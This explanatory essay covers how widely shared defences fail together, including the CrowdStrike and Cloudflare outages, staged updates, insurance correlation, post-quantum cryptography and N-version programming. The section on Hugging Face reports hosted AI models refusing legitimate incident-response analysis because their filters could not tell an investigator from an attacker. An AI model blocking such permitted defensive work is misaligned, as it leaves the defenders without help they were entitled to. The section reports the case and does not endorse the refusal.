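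Arce does not say which effect is usually larger, because his method gives the direction of each effect but not its size. For example, it predicts that AI will increase both attack and defence by making them cheaper, but not which side will gain more. He cites several studies in which larger companies or more popular web software suffered more attacks, and found none with the opposite result. Those studies support the link between size and attacks but do not show that better security caused the growth.

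A large provider can also be better defended than a small one and still suffer more breaches. Geer, Jardine and Leverett point out that even a small chance of failure adds up over many attacks. If a small provider stops 99% of attacks and faces 10 a year, its chance of at least one breach is about 10%. A large provider that stops 99.9% but faces 1,000 attacks has a 63% chance. It would have to stop 99.99% to be as safe as the small one. But size can help it reach that rate, since an antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner.

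Competition may improve security across the market. In Arce's model, when one platform strengthens its defences, the other has reason to do the same to avoid losing users. After worms damaged Microsoft's reputation, sellers of Linux advertised their systems as more secure, and in October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a monthly schedule. Such advertising can mislead buyers, because a low number of attacks on a little-used system may reflect only its small market share.

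## CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and other shared defences that failed their users together

A widely used defence can fail all its users at once even if no attacker finds a flaw in it. Security companies send all their customers frequent updates based on what they learn from attacks, and a faulty update reaches those customers as quickly as a good one.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program used mainly by organisations. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can watch every other program and block malware early, but an error in the kernel usually crashes the whole computer.

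CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out files describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. It treated these files as settings rather than code, and did not release them in stages because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks.

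CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to detection patterns that had 21 fields when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The patterns belonged to a feature introduced in version 7.11 of Falcon in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The company's tests also used a wildcard there, and four updates in March and April worked normally.

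At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern with a real condition in the 21st field. The pattern passed the software check for new files because the check was written to expect 21 values from Falcon. The next time Windows reported a named pipe, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

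Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Yet it grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut people off from health care and banking, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Microsoft said the disruption was so wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Measuring the risk as a share of all Windows computers would therefore have made it look small. Macs and Linux computers did not crash, which supports the 2003 argument for mixing operating systems.

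Millions of computers needed repair at the same time, so each customer probably waited longer for help than they would have after an isolated fault. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to the repairs.

### What staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of computers first and waits to see whether they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, 85,000 would have gone down. The fault crashed a computer the next time a program used a named pipe, so the company would probably have noticed within minutes, and the other 8.4 million would have kept running.

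Releasing an update to a small group first is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects one computer in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in a group of 100 and a 63% chance in a group of 10,000. But that fault would have crashed only about 850 of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage. Staged releases therefore work best against the faults that would do the most damage.

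A staged release can still miss a dormant fault. Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor was released in stages in February and passed because no pattern yet used the 21st field. Staying a version or two behind probably did not help, since the flaw was nearly five months old by July. Each change needs its own trial, even if it only alters settings. After the outage, CrowdStrike began testing every new pattern and releasing it in stages.

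Staging also delays protection. Let f be the chance that an update is faulty, L the loss if a computer receives a faulty one, t the waiting time in hours, and a the average loss from each hour without the update. For a computer outside the first group, waiting is worthwhile when

f × L > t × a

This assumes that the first group always reveals the fault. If one update in 10,000 is faulty and a crash costs $1,000, waiting saves an average of 10 cents per update. An hour's delay is then worthwhile if an hour without the update costs less than 10 cents. During a fast-moving attack, that cost might rise to $1 an hour, and waiting more than six minutes would cost more than it saves. A company might therefore hold routine updates for hours and release urgent ones after a brief trial.

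CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they install these files. This helps a hospital that wants to test each update on a few computers, but every customer would prefer that others install it first. If they all wait a day, a faulty update reaches them all a day later. As with free-riding, those who wait benefit from the risk others take, so waiting works only if the company or some of its customers agree to install updates early.

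### Cloudflare's bot detection file

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up delivery and filters out attacks. One of its defences uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program, and websites can use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model uses a file that lists the features of a request it should examine. Cloudflare (2025) explained after its outage of 18 November 2025 that it refreshed this file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

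At 11:05 UTC that day, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that generates the file. The query that listed the features did not specify which database to search, and it now found a second copy of them. Cloudflare's newer traffic software had room for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in normal use. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, although an increase from 60 features to over 200 would mean that it more than tripled.)

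Websites began returning error pages before 11:30. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, found that a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks were failing within minutes. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among the services affected. ChatGPT could fail for users even if its models were working, because users have to pass through the defence to reach them.

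Cloudflare was making the database change gradually. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so for a while the network received a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. Websites recovered and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30. The gradual rollout made the problem harder to diagnose and did not protect customers, because each bad file still went to the whole network at once.

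An older version of the traffic software depended on the same file, but customers using it did not see these errors. Instead, it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors. Websites that ignored the scores were unaffected.

Cloudflare's planned repairs included checking its own files as strictly as files from users and adding more switches to turn off a feature across the network. They did not include releasing the bot file in stages. A strict check may be the better remedy, because the software could reject a bad file and keep using the previous one without delaying good updates. But such checks catch only the errors their designers anticipated, and CrowdStrike's check approved the file that crashed Windows. Testing the bot file in one location for a few minutes would probably also have caught Cloudflare's fault, though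 bot scores everywhere else would have been slightly older.

Cloudflare could also let traffic through without a score when bot detection fails. That would keep websites online, but an attacker who found a way to crash the detector could get past it. The right choice depends on the website. A newspaper might accept some unwanted bots to avoid an outage, while a bank might rather close its login page for an hour than let them in.

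### When a hosted model refused forensic work

A defence can also fail its users while it is running normally. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its systems. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, a job that would normally take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models through the providers' online services. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

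The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, they finished the analysis in hours, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on Hugging Face's computers.

When Fortune (2026) covered the disclosure, Hugging Face had not named the models that refused. The company identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Having access to two models did not solve the problem, because both came from one provider and refused much of the same work. GLM-5.2 was a useful fallback because it ran on Hugging Face's own machines, outside Anthropic's filters.

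Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Diana Kelley also recommends a self-hosted model as a backup, not a replacement for providers' filters. She says no leading provider offers a way for genuine incident responders to verify themselves and get access. Verification would help companies that cannot run a large model themselves, but it would also give attackers a reason to impersonate responders or steal their accounts.

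The cost of this fallback varies widely. Hugging Face already had the hardware and expertise. One reader of its disclosure worried that smaller companies did not, and another replied that four desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. Staff also need to install the model and practise with it, and the hardware may get little use between emergencies.

### Separate AI systems with common suppliers

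An organisation with two AI products may believe that one is a fallback for the other when both depend on the same supplier. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by the Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, examines this problem. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report distinguishes two risks. "Concentration" is dependence on a common provider, such as a cloud company or the developer of a model that several products use. "Correlation" is the tendency of separate systems to fail in similar ways because they use similar data, assumptions or decision logic, even if they share no supplier.

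A second supplier can protect against an outage at the first if the two really are separate, but it may do nothing about a wrong decision that both systems make. Such an error may go unnoticed until customers complain or sue. Researchers have directly tested how often AI models from different companies make the same mistakes.

The report sorts risks by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). They range from limited losses that existing insurance can cover in principle to systemic losses whose causes and size are almost impossible to determine in advance. Very large losses might need support from governments as well as insurers, as terrorism and natural disasters sometimes do.

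For insurers, even a slight correlation matters. Suppose an insurer has n customers, each with a chance p of making a claim in a given year, and that r is the correlation between any two customers' claims. The standard deviation of the number of claims is

√(n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)r])

If the insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a claim, it expects 10 claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. The average stays at 10, but the insurer has to hold much more money for a bad year.

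The report's evidence is limited. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often AI systems fail together or what this costs. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a similar warning from another company in the industry. Both companies know a great deal about claims, but they also sell protection against the risks they describe. Zurich's report suggests watching for rising premiums and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. These signs were mixed at most in August 2026, when, according to Cueto, Reuters reported that several insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

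### Do large providers prevent more loss than they cause?

Supporters of large shared providers can argue that outages are rare while attacks happen every day. The Geneva Association (2026) describes cyber incidents as a persistent risk whose financial impact is rising sharply. Cloudflare said the November outage was its only one in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. Three hours in six years is about 0.006% of the time. That figure leaves out smaller failures, and ThousandEyes notes another Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025. Even so, a website that dropped the service to avoid outages could easily lose more to attacks.

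Whether this holds for society as a whole depends on how much worse it is for many organisations to fail on the same day than on different days. In an invented example, 1,000 undefended firms each have a 5% chance a year of an attack that closes them for 10 days, so together they lose an average of 500 days a year. A shared product stops 80% of these attacks, but once every five years a faulty update closes all 1,000 firms for a day. The firms then lose an average of 100 days a year to attacks and 200 to outages.

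If firms close at the same time, however, each lost day may do more harm. Patients, for example, cannot go to the next hospital if it has closed too. The table compares the shared product with two alternatives. The first is a market of ten smaller products that stop only 70% of attacks and have equally frequent faults, but on different days. The second is the shared product with staged updates, which catch three quarters of the faults before they spread but let slightly more attacks through, so the product stops 79%.

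| Arrangement | Yearly loss if a shared outage is no worse per firm | If it is twice as bad | If it is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| One shared product | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Ten smaller products | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| One shared product with staged updates | 155 | 205 | 255 |

The reply is right if simultaneous failure adds little harm. Ten weaker products beat the unstaged shared product once simultaneous failure makes the harm more than 1.25 times as great, and if it doubles the harm, the unstaged shared product is no better than having no defence. With staged updates, the shared product beats the ten unstaged products in every column. If the ten smaller suppliers staged their updates too, their total would fall to about 205 days, and they would again beat the shared product whenever simultaneous failure more than doubled the harm.

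Neither CrowdStrike's nor Cloudflare's account includes an estimate of this extra harm, or of the losses that its product prevented in ordinary times. The reply is therefore plausible for most individual customers but unproven for airlines and hospitals, where people rely on one to fill in when another fails. Even where the reply is correct, it does not justify sending untested updates to everybody at once.

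### The cost of a second supplier

An organisation can divide its computers between two security products, so that a faulty update stops only half of them. It will have outages about twice as often, but each will be half the size, and an airline can do much more with half its computers than with none. However, the organisation has to pay for two contracts and train staff on both products, and an intruder can look for weaknesses in two products instead of one.

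Installing both products on every computer would increase the risk of an outage. If each has a 2% chance of crashing the computer in a given year, the combined risk is almost 4%. The second product may catch attacks that the first misses, but it cannot prevent the first from crashing the computer.

For a website, a second supplier can wait on standby until the first one fails. The standby needs the same blocking rules, kept up to date, and the owner needs a way to switch that does not depend on the failed supplier. During the November outage, most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. A website that bypasses its filter to get back online loses the filter's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask after this kind of improvised response, including who approved emergency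 routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

The value of a standby also depends on how often it fails along with the main supplier. If an outage costs a company $100,000 and has a 20% chance of happening each year, a standby that always works is worth up to $20,000 a year. If the standby has a 50% chance of failing in the same outage, perhaps because both suppliers use one cloud company, it is worth up to $10,000 a year. Zurich therefore advises companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can switch.

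A backup can also become less valuable as more companies rely on it. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of web traffic and its main rival handles 20%, with enough spare capacity to take on another 6%. If a tenth of the first supplier's customers plan to switch to the rival in an outage, the rival can serve them all. If every customer has the same plan, it can serve only one in ten, so each has paid for a backup that will probably be full. As Cloudflare recovered from its outage, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel, which was a small version of the same problem. Companies can avoid the rush by reserving capacity in advance or running a model on their own hardware, but both cost more.

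## Cryptographic standards and backups built on different mathematics

Once spammers understood greylisting, they knew how to defeat it. Cryptographers, by contrast, assume that attackers understand a cipher completely but don't have the key, a secret number that each user generates at random. To find a key, an attacker would have to make an impossibly large number of guesses or discover a fast way to solve a mathematical problem for which none is known. An attacker who learns one user's key learns nothing about another's, so a cipher need not become less effective as more people adopt it.

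AES, the most widely used cipher, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find one user's key. If a billion people encrypted the same known message, the attacker could compare each guess with all billion results and would find somebody's key after about 11,000 years. But the chance that the key belonged to any particular user would be one in a billion, so the other users don't add to anyone's risk.

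Users can lose this protection if they share more than the design. In Diffie-Hellman, an older method, two computers agree on a secret using a public prime number, and many servers used the same few primes. In 2015, the researchers who discovered the Logjam attack showed that most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. For one 512-bit prime, that work took them a week, after which they could break each connection in about a minute. Every server that used the prime made the week of work more worthwhile for an attacker, as in the earlier example with 100 deployers. A long enough prime makes the work impractical.

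### Scrutiny and its limits

A widely used cipher attracts experts who try to break it, and each year in which they fail is evidence that it is sound. Suppose a new scheme has a probability f of containing a fatal flaw, and experts would find such a flaw with probability d in any year. After n years without a break, the probability that it has one is

f(1 − d)ⁿ / [f(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − f]

With f = 20%, heavy scrutiny (d = 30%) and light scrutiny (d = 5%) give very different results:

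| Years without a break | Chance of a flaw after heavy scrutiny | Chance of a flaw after light scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 13% |

Scrutiny can expose a weak scheme before many people depend on it, though it doesn't strengthen the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code.

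When someone finds a flaw in a shared cipher, other users benefit only if that person reports it. A popular cipher also attracts spies, and the more people use it, the more spies gain by keeping a flaw secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, already knew about the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

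Wide use also raises the total loss if the mathematical problem turns out to be easy to solve, because every user loses protection and needs a replacement at the same time. Switching to a new cipher doesn't protect messages already sent. The NSA warned in a December 2026 press release that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

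### How SIKE fell in an hour

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that have long protected the internet. Nobody has built one, but the US standards body NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements since 2016. NIST's July 2022 *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* announcement listed SIKE and three other schemes for further evaluation.

SIKE's security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret route between two elliptic curves. Each step of the route was an isogeny, which is a map from one elliptic curve to another. Each user followed a secret route from a public starting curve and published the curve at the end. Finding the route still seems to be hard for someone who knows only those two curves. However, each user also published where the route sent certain points on the starting curve, so that two users could combine their routes into a shared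 secret.

Less than four weeks after NIST's announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed how to work out the route from those extra points, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Their attack recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. It also worked on longer keys.

The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and cryptographers had long been suspicious of the extra points. But SIKE had few users, and Kani's theorem came from a branch of mathematics few cryptographers studied, so the method probably received fairly light scrutiny in its eleven years.

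### Why NIST chose HQC

In August 2024, NIST published ML-KEM, its main post-quantum standard for general encryption. ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel. They then use that key to encrypt their data with a cipher such as AES. On 11 March 2025, NIST chose a second mechanism, HQC, as a backup. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project, said the agency wanted a fallback based on different mathematics in case ML-KEM proved vulnerable.

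ML-KEM hides its secret in linear equations with small errors. Without the errors, the equations would be easy to solve by eliminating one unknown at a time. With them, elimination combines the errors until they hide the solution. Solving the equations is equivalent to finding the point closest to a given target in a lattice, a regular grid that here has hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates a whole block of equations. This keeps its keys small but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

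HQC uses error-correcting codes, which add spare bits to a message so the receiver can repair a damaged copy. The sender deliberately damages the encoded message, and the receiver's secret key removes enough of the damage for the code to repair the rest. An eavesdropper sees what looks like a random code, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

The two problems are loosely related. Both involve linear equations with errors, and HQC has a repeating structure of its own. But the errors are small shifts in numbers for ML-KEM and flipped bits for HQC, and the best known attacks also differ.

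NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) compares HQC with two other code-based schemes, BIKE and Classic McEliece, and with SIKE. PQShield's *NIST selects HQC for Standardization* attributes NIST's choice to HQC's more stable security analysis and its well-understood rate of decryption failures, which occur when the receiver cannot repair a message. Bernstein (2025) disputed the comparison in *Classic McEliece*, a post to NIST's mailing list. He argued that one of the report's resource figures for Classic McEliece was four times too high, and that the scheme was by far the most efficient post-quantum option for some uses.

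HQC needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, which remains NIST's recommendation. NIST also did not plan to finish the HQC standard until 2027. HQC is a backup only for encryption. NIST already had a separate backup, SPHINCS+, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of lattices like ML-KEM's. It does not threaten ML-KEM in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

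n^(f(k)·log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and f(k) grows with k. ML-KEM fixes n at 256, so with logarithms to base 2 the formula becomes 2^(64·f(k)). CIRG says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. If somebody found an improvement that reduced f(k) to 2, however, the formula would give 2¹²⁸, about the number of keys in AES.

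Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, so the new algorithm exploits the same structure that makes ML-KEM efficient. CIRG recommends continuing the move to ML-KEM, because a quantum computer could break the older methods far more easily. It also strongly recommends standardising more schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

### Hybrid key exchange

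A backup such as HQC protects only traffic sent after people switch to it. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, and ML-KEM is broken in 2032. Even if the hospital switches to HQC within a month, anyone who has recorded its traffic since 2026 can read six years of records.

A hybrid key exchange uses two schemes from the start. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, an internet standard by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues from August 2026, defines three versions for the protocol that protects web connections. The most widely used combines ML-KEM with X25519, an older method based on elliptic curves. The browser and the server run both exchanges, producing two 32-byte secrets. They join the secrets and derive the connection's key from all 64 bytes, so an attacker who breaks one scheme still lacks the other 32 bytes.

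In 2019, for example, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on some connections from the Chrome browser, always together with X25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, X25519 still protected any recorded traffic from the trial.

Most of the extra size comes from ML-KEM:

| Key exchange | Browser sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
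| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| P-384 curve with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes |

Adding X25519 to an ML-KEM key exchange takes only 64 more bytes, an increase of less than 3%. Adding HQC at a similar level of security takes about 13,500 bytes, which would make the exchange nearly seven times the size of today's usual hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519. However, a large quantum computer would break X25519 and should not break HQC, so the X25519 hybrid protects against a failure of ML-KEM only until such a computer exists.

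Hybrids also add complexity. Programs must run the safety checks for both schemes and drop the connection if either exchange fails, so a fault in one half can cause an outage. The order of the two secrets also varies, because US government rules require the first to come from an approved and certified scheme. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the same combination might not be secure in other protocols. They also point out that if both halves use the same faulty random number generator, a leak through one can expose the other, even if the two schemes rely on different mathematics.

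### The statement of 5 December 2026

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed", so wide use did not create them. The companies say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected, and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research.

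OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop cryptographic attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported the same plans on 6 December.

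The US government had responded before the companies spoke publicly. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed the discovery and said they saw no immediate threat. On 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to accelerate their plans and expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that NIST's assessment seems to cover only Anthropic's published lattice work, not the secret findings.

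Outside experts have had to guess which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The NSA's list of methods to look for includes these curves but omits RSA, an older public-key method, and the larger P-384 curve. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys. According to Soghoian, Schneier has since said that a reliable source told him the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. This supports Valsorda's reading, but it is hearsay, and cryptographers may call a scheme broken even if attacks on it are still impractical.

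If Valsorda is right, a connection that uses X25519 alone is at risk, but one that combines it with ML-KEM is still safe. He recommends moving to that hybrid. The NSA used to oppose hybrids because they complicate systems, but now permits them.

Within a week, AI had weakened confidence, at least in theory, in the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and exposed real weaknesses in older cryptography. Schemes based on different mathematics can therefore still fail around the same time if one advance in mathematical ability lets attackers break both. However, Valsorda finds the lattice result somewhat reassuring because it shows that the companies are studying ML-KEM and that the best attack they have found is purely theoretical. CIRG wants the companies to report which schemes resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, which would make such reassurance easier to judge.

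### One standard or several?

A single standard concentrates expert attention and leaves programmers with less code to get right. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family. The case for having several standards is that experts can miss a flaw, as they did with SIKE.

The value of a second scheme depends on how people use it. Take the two schemes from the scrutiny example after ten years, one heavily studied with a 0.7% chance of a fatal flaw and one lightly studied with a 13% chance, and assume that the flaws are independent:

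| Arrangement | Average user's risk | Chance that everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the heavily studied scheme | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half use each scheme | 6.9% | 0.09% |
| Everyone accepts either scheme | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Everyone uses both in a hybrid | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Splitting users between the schemes makes a total failure less likely but raises the average user's risk tenfold. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, smaller groups gave attackers less reason to build a workaround, but a flaw in the mathematics exists no matter how few people use the scheme. Splitting users is worthwhile only if failing together is far worse than failing separately, or if the second scheme is nearly as well studied as the first.

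Accepting either of two schemes is the worst arrangement, because an attacker can choose the weaker one. The Logjam attack exploited servers that still supported 512-bit primes because of US export limits in the 1990s. An attacker who could alter the traffic made the server use these primes, even though both sides supported stronger ones. Signatures have a similar problem during a migration, because a forger can use an old scheme for as long as others accept it. Adding a new standard therefore may not help until users remove the old one.

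The hybrid has the lowest risk in the table, but the table leaves out programming mistakes. If the extra code has more than about a 0.6% chance of a bug that exposes both halves, the heavily studied scheme is safer on its own. That is the strongest reason to prefer a single scheme. With X25519 and ML-KEM, the hybrid still seems the better choice for now, because X25519 is mature, adds few bytes and protects against a flaw in ML-KEM.

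HQC's size makes it harder to justify for everyday use, but it makes sense as a backup, and in a hybrid with ML-KEM for records that must stay secret for decades. A backup is useful only if systems can switch schemes quickly and correctly. Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost much more than a planned one and to risk taking important systems down. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned ML-KEM users that a mistake in a hasty switch was a greater danger to their secrets than the new attack. Organisations can reduce both risks by practising the switch before they need it and trying it on a few systems first, as with staged software updates.

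## Do independently written programs and different safety methods fail separately?

A hybrid key exchange is safe as long as its two schemes don't share a flaw. Since the late 1970s, some software engineers have relied on the same assumption for whole programs. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give.

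If versions fail independently, the gain is very large. When three versions each fail on a share p of inputs, the vote fails only if at least two of them do:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.1%, each version alone fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, while the vote fails on about 3. Some supporters concluded that teams could test each version less. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

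### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program. The program read radar data and used 15 conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests, which they compared to about 20 years of use, and checked the results against those of a well-tested reference program.

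The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

To see whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is

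P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

They worked out P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails, in a similar way. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126 in a million. The actual number of such tests was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university would not by themselves explain them. One fault involved the case where three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point the program chooses, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed.

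### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that the students had worked too casually. He argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In UCLA's own experiment, teams wrote six programs in six languages and fixed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

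In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA had counted the wrong thing, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. UCLA had not published how often its programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also dictated the algorithms, which left little room for different designs. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The evidence therefore favours Knight and Leveson, although nobody had tested whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures on the same problem.

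Another critic, Mark Joseph, pointed out that a vote gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error. If they all give different answers, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

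### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programmers can work in complete isolation and still fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in a 1985 model, which they set out in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Write θ(x) for the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. For any one input, two teams' programs fail independently. Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ²:

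P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The variance adds to that rate unless every input is equally hard, in which case the variance is zero.

Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.1%. A majority vote of three programs fails on 0.28% of inputs, compared with 0.03% under independence. The vote is still worth having because it cuts failures by about 70%, but it fails about nine times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would expect.

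### Deliberately different methods

Teams might do better if they found different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods on purpose, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

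Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than chance would produce. In the example above, the result depends on how many hard inputs the two methods have in common:

| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Inputs on which both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.05% |
| A tenth | 0.01%, the same as under independence |
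| None | 0% |

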